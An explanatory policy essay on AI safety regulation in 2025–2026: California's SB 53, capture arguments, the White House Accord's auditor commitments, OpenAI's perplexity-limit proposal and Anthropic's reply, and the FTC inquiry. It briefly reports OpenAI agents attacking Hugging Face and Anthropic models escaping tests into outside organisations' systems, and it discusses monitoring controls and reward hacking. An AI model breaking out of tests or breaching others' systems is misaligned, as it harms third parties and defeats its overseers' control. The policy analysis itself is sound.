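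OpenAI's public position changed after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 its global affairs team posted on LinkedIn that California should strengthen SB 53. In the passages quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asks for better cybersecurity throughout a model's development and mandatory monitoring during training and evaluation to catch conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information.

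OpenAI's position did change, since it had fought SB 1047 two years earlier. But its request closely matches the failure that had just embarrassed it, and it would probably have had to improve its monitoring anyway. In its post, OpenAI also hoped that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, which would suit it because it dislikes having to follow several different laws. Support for state-assigned auditors or larger fines would be stronger evidence of a change of mind, because those would reduce OpenAI's control.

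### Two opposite charges of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was alleging capture in Stigler's sense, through rules that burden rivals. Dario Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

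Amodei's account of the law was nearly right, but a developer below the revenue threshold still has some duties if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Training on that scale costs far more than most start-ups could afford. A start-up that builds on another company's model does not appear to be covered, because the law counts the computing power a developer itself uses.

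The distribution of compliance costs also counts against Sacks's theory. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay almost nothing, while Anthropic would pay the full cost. The very largest developers would have some advantage, because a bill of $5 million a year, for example, would take 1% of revenue from the smallest company subject to all the requirements and a smaller share from larger ones.

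Anthropic's 2024 letters are further evidence against the charge that it was trying to burden small rivals. The company asked that the state be allowed to raise the size threshold, so that the law would cover fewer developers over time. It also wanted a higher bar for treating a modified version of someone else's model as a new one.

Anthropic could still gain an advantage over competitors of its own size. It already had a framework, while some large developers had none or only a vague one, so a legal requirement would cost them more. But any rule that makes careless firms match careful ones gives the careful firms this advantage, and a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would support it too.

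Later incidents make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the dangers it warned about to sell regulation. In August 2024 it told Newsom that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away, and its earlier letter had warned of systems acting destructively on their own. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got out of tests and into the systems of three outside organisations. These incidents fell well short of the catastrophes the letters described.

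The opposite charge, that companies wrote weak rules for themselves, has much better evidence. The law takes its central idea from company frameworks and lets the companies decide what those frameworks contain. An official analysis records that legislators removed audits, cut the maximum fine by 90% and narrowed the whistleblower rules to satisfy opponents, several of them industry groups. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Such direct evidence is unusual in disputes about capture, because there is rarely such a clear record of what lobbyists achieved.

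Some of the changes were defensible, because officials lacked experience in 2024 and a detailed list of tests written then would have been obsolete by 2026. But that does not justify the smaller fine or the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules. It is also a weak reason for dropping the audit requirement, which would have started in 2030 and given everyone five years to work out what auditors should check.

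In Moss and Carpenter's terms, this looks like weak capture of the corrosive kind. The public still gets published frameworks, a ban on misleading safety claims and at least some reports that it lacked before, at little cost to small companies, so the law is worth repairing. California's legislators return on 7 December and can then introduce bills based on the November proposals. The trade groups that won the concessions in 2025 will be able to ask for them again.

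## The White House accord and its external auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to bring in outside auditors voluntarily. Seven weeks later, California's agencies recommended compulsory testing by licensed auditors. The one-page accord does not specify who may act as an auditor or what happens to a company that fails an audit. The signers also agreed to set safety standards together. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly disagreeing about how to measure what such a standard might limit.

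### The four layers

Six executives signed the accord for their companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

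Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
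4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

If an AI agent escapes from a test and reaches the internet, the controls should raise an alarm, and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed. Ideally, the auditor should have tested the alarm beforehand. The directors should keep pursuing the matter until someone has repaired the barrier.

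The companies also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The accord states that, as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..." (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

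President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July and September 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House fact sheet, 2024). Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made some safety reporting compulsory, lasted until Trump's first day back in office (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). The voluntary promises led to a federal requirement within about three months, and the next president removed it just as easily.

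### Deadlines for the end of January

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. SpaceX took part on behalf of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
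| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditor may arrive a month before the company has any standards to audit. The board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect. At that point, an auditor could confirm that the controls exist on paper but would have little evidence of whether they work. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

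The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's own monitoring works, but the White House statement of 3 December, quoted by The Standard, describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". The difference may only be loose drafting, but an auditor that did the monitoring would later have to judge its own work.

### What the accord leaves open

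The accord has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) noted. A company could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model, or one that already sells it safety software. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to show it to the government or the public.

The nearest thing to a standard in the accord is whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if it catches half. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

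Some of the companies that signed the White House accord also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Its signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The White House accord now has deadlines and calls for outside audits without that qualification, but it has no system of incident alerts. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, so neither agreement covers all the leading developers.

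### How financial auditors stay independent

Financial auditors have the same basic conflict of interest, since the company whose accounts they check pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both sums at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States.

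| Safeguard | In financial audit | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Accountants need a licence, and their firm must register with a public overseer | Only approved evaluators could do the audit |
| Limits on other work | An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or act as its management | An evaluator could not build or sell the safeguards it checks |
| Rotation | The lead partner must hand over after five years | The lead evaluator would change, perhaps sooner |
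| Hiring | Independent directors appoint and pay the auditor | The accord's board committee would do the same |
| Public overseer | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can punish them | A public body would review a sample of audits |
| Departure | The company must report a change of auditor within four business days and disclose disagreements | The company would publish when an evaluator left, and why |

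The six companies could adopt several of these measures by 31 December without any new law. Each board committee could choose the auditor itself, bar it from selling the company anything else, and promise to announce the auditor's departure. Rotating whole firms would be harder, because few organizations can test a frontier model and a new firm would need months to learn how the company's systems work. Rotating only the people in charge of the audit would keep some of that knowledge.

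Licensing auditors and overseeing them publicly requires a government. California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, and Illinois already requires safety audits. At the federal level, the testing centre inside NIST has suitable expertise, but its own position is too unsettled for it to take responsibility for auditors as well.

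The lack of an independent standard is a bigger obstacle. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules that someone else wrote, whereas an AI auditor under the accord would mostly check a company against its own minimum standards. Even good rules don't guarantee good audits. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before it collapsed in 2020.

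METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, avoids part of the conflict of interest by accepting no payment for its evaluations. Donations fund it, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also needs for its own research, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. For a report published on 5 November, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

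Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

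Both reasons are plausible, but they come from the company under review. Financial auditing addresses this problem by making the auditor's opinion public and keeping its working papers confidential, while allowing the public overseer to read them. An AI auditor could likewise publish its conclusions and show the full evidence to an official body, which would decide whether each redaction was necessary.

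### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

The promise to set standards together led to a concrete proposal on 22 November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits to their models' capability and measure them partly by perplexity. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, Sam Altman linked the proposal to the accord's commitment on standards. Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

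Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the two tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0625, or 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

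Developers usually report the logarithm of this number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. Small changes in log-perplexity can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

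OpenAI calculated these scores on a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the code. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported a score of 0.819.

Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Suppose one model splits an eight-letter word into four tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another splits it into two and gives each 0.25. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/16, so they predict it equally well, but their perplexities are 2 and 4. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested correcting for this by measuring bits per byte instead. Both models would then score 0.5, which is four bits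 divided by eight bytes.

Pachocki acknowledged that companies are difficult to compare and, more basically, that perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, Mint's *Explained* reports that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without reducing its perplexity.

### Anthropic's reply

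Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made that problem his main objection on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores he used. The capability index is Anthropic's in-house version of one from the research group Epoch AI, and higher scores mean more capable models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
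| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining score, while their capability index rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score or to pursue aims its developer did not want, so the limit could make models less safe. Kaplan preferred a combination of approaches, including capability tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside companies.

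Kaplan's evidence is strong, but it mostly counts against using perplexity alone, and OpenAI had proposed combining it with other evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic also have different interests in which measure is chosen. A limit based on perplexity would first restrict whoever had the best pretrained model and would not restrict reinforcement learning, while a limit based on Anthropic's index would depend on tests that Anthropic selected. Both companies published numbers that competitors could use, which suggests they wanted to do more than look good, but a developer still knows better than anyone which measure it can most easily satisfy. An outside body should therefore choose the test text, keep it secret, run the measurements itself and also test the finished models.

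Kaplan's post also shows how much a compute threshold can miss. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53, California's binding alternative to such promises, covers only models trained with more than that, so it may not cover many of Anthropic's recent models.

OpenAI's essay proposed an agreement among developers and gave governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei published a different plan the same day, in which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei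 welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, but argued that self-regulation was not enough.

### Self-policing or a barrier to rivals

Critics of the accord disagree about whom it harms. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". In this view, the companies gave the White House a reason not to regulate them and promised little they were not already doing.

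The newsletter AI Central sees the accord as a barrier to competitors, because the signers already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the signers would already meet rules they had written themselves, while smaller developers would have to build everything from nothing. The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voiced a similar suspicion two weeks before the accord, saying that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic, but Amodei had just asked for such an exemption so that competitors could coordinate a slowdown.

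For now, the criticism that the accord lets companies police themselves fits better than the criticism that it creates a barrier for small developers, because it imposes nothing on companies that did not sign. Whether it becomes a barrier depends on what Congress does with it. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many of the accord's principles. A law that exempted small developers would remove most of the burden that AI Central fears. But if it let companies choose their own standards, it would still confirm Khan's objection.

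The signers' regular meetings could harm competitors even without a law. Six large companies could agree on a "best practice" that suits their products, without input from smaller developers or consumer groups. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought companies could discuss safety without an antitrust exemption. Publishing the agenda and conclusions of each meeting would help outsiders distinguish safety discussions from collusion.

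A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic is more direct evidence of what one signer wants the law to say. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of Mythos. These are evidence that the company is sincere, but it could still propose a law that favors its own interests too much.

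The signers defend the accord as a beginning. Amodei called it "a start", Zuckerberg said that the controls and audits should give people more confidence in each lab's technology, and Huang argued that safety is how companies earn trust. Speed may be a better defence, since the companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, and Congress rarely passes and enforces a law that quickly. Legislators could also learn from the auditors' early mistakes what a compulsory system needs, provided the companies let them see the reports.

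### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, the agency confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed both companies for information about possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The inquiry is not about competition, so it will probably not settle whether safety rules protect incumbents.

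The FTC could give the accord some of the force it lacks. The agency has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as a false privacy policy, as deceptive practices. If a signer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when the auditor was neither independent nor allowed to see them, the FTC might have a case. Vague promises would be much harder to enforce this way.

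The inquiry could also discourage the auditors the accord needs. The FTC was expected to examine METR too, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Scrutiny of evaluators is reasonable, since the public relies on their judgement, but a small nonprofit has less money for lawyers than the companies it evaluates.

Ferguson chairs the agency that is investigating two of the signers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force he also attended the 3 December meeting that set the signers' deadlines. An official who helped negotiate a voluntary promise may be reluctant to declare it broken, although he will also know exactly what the companies agreed to do.
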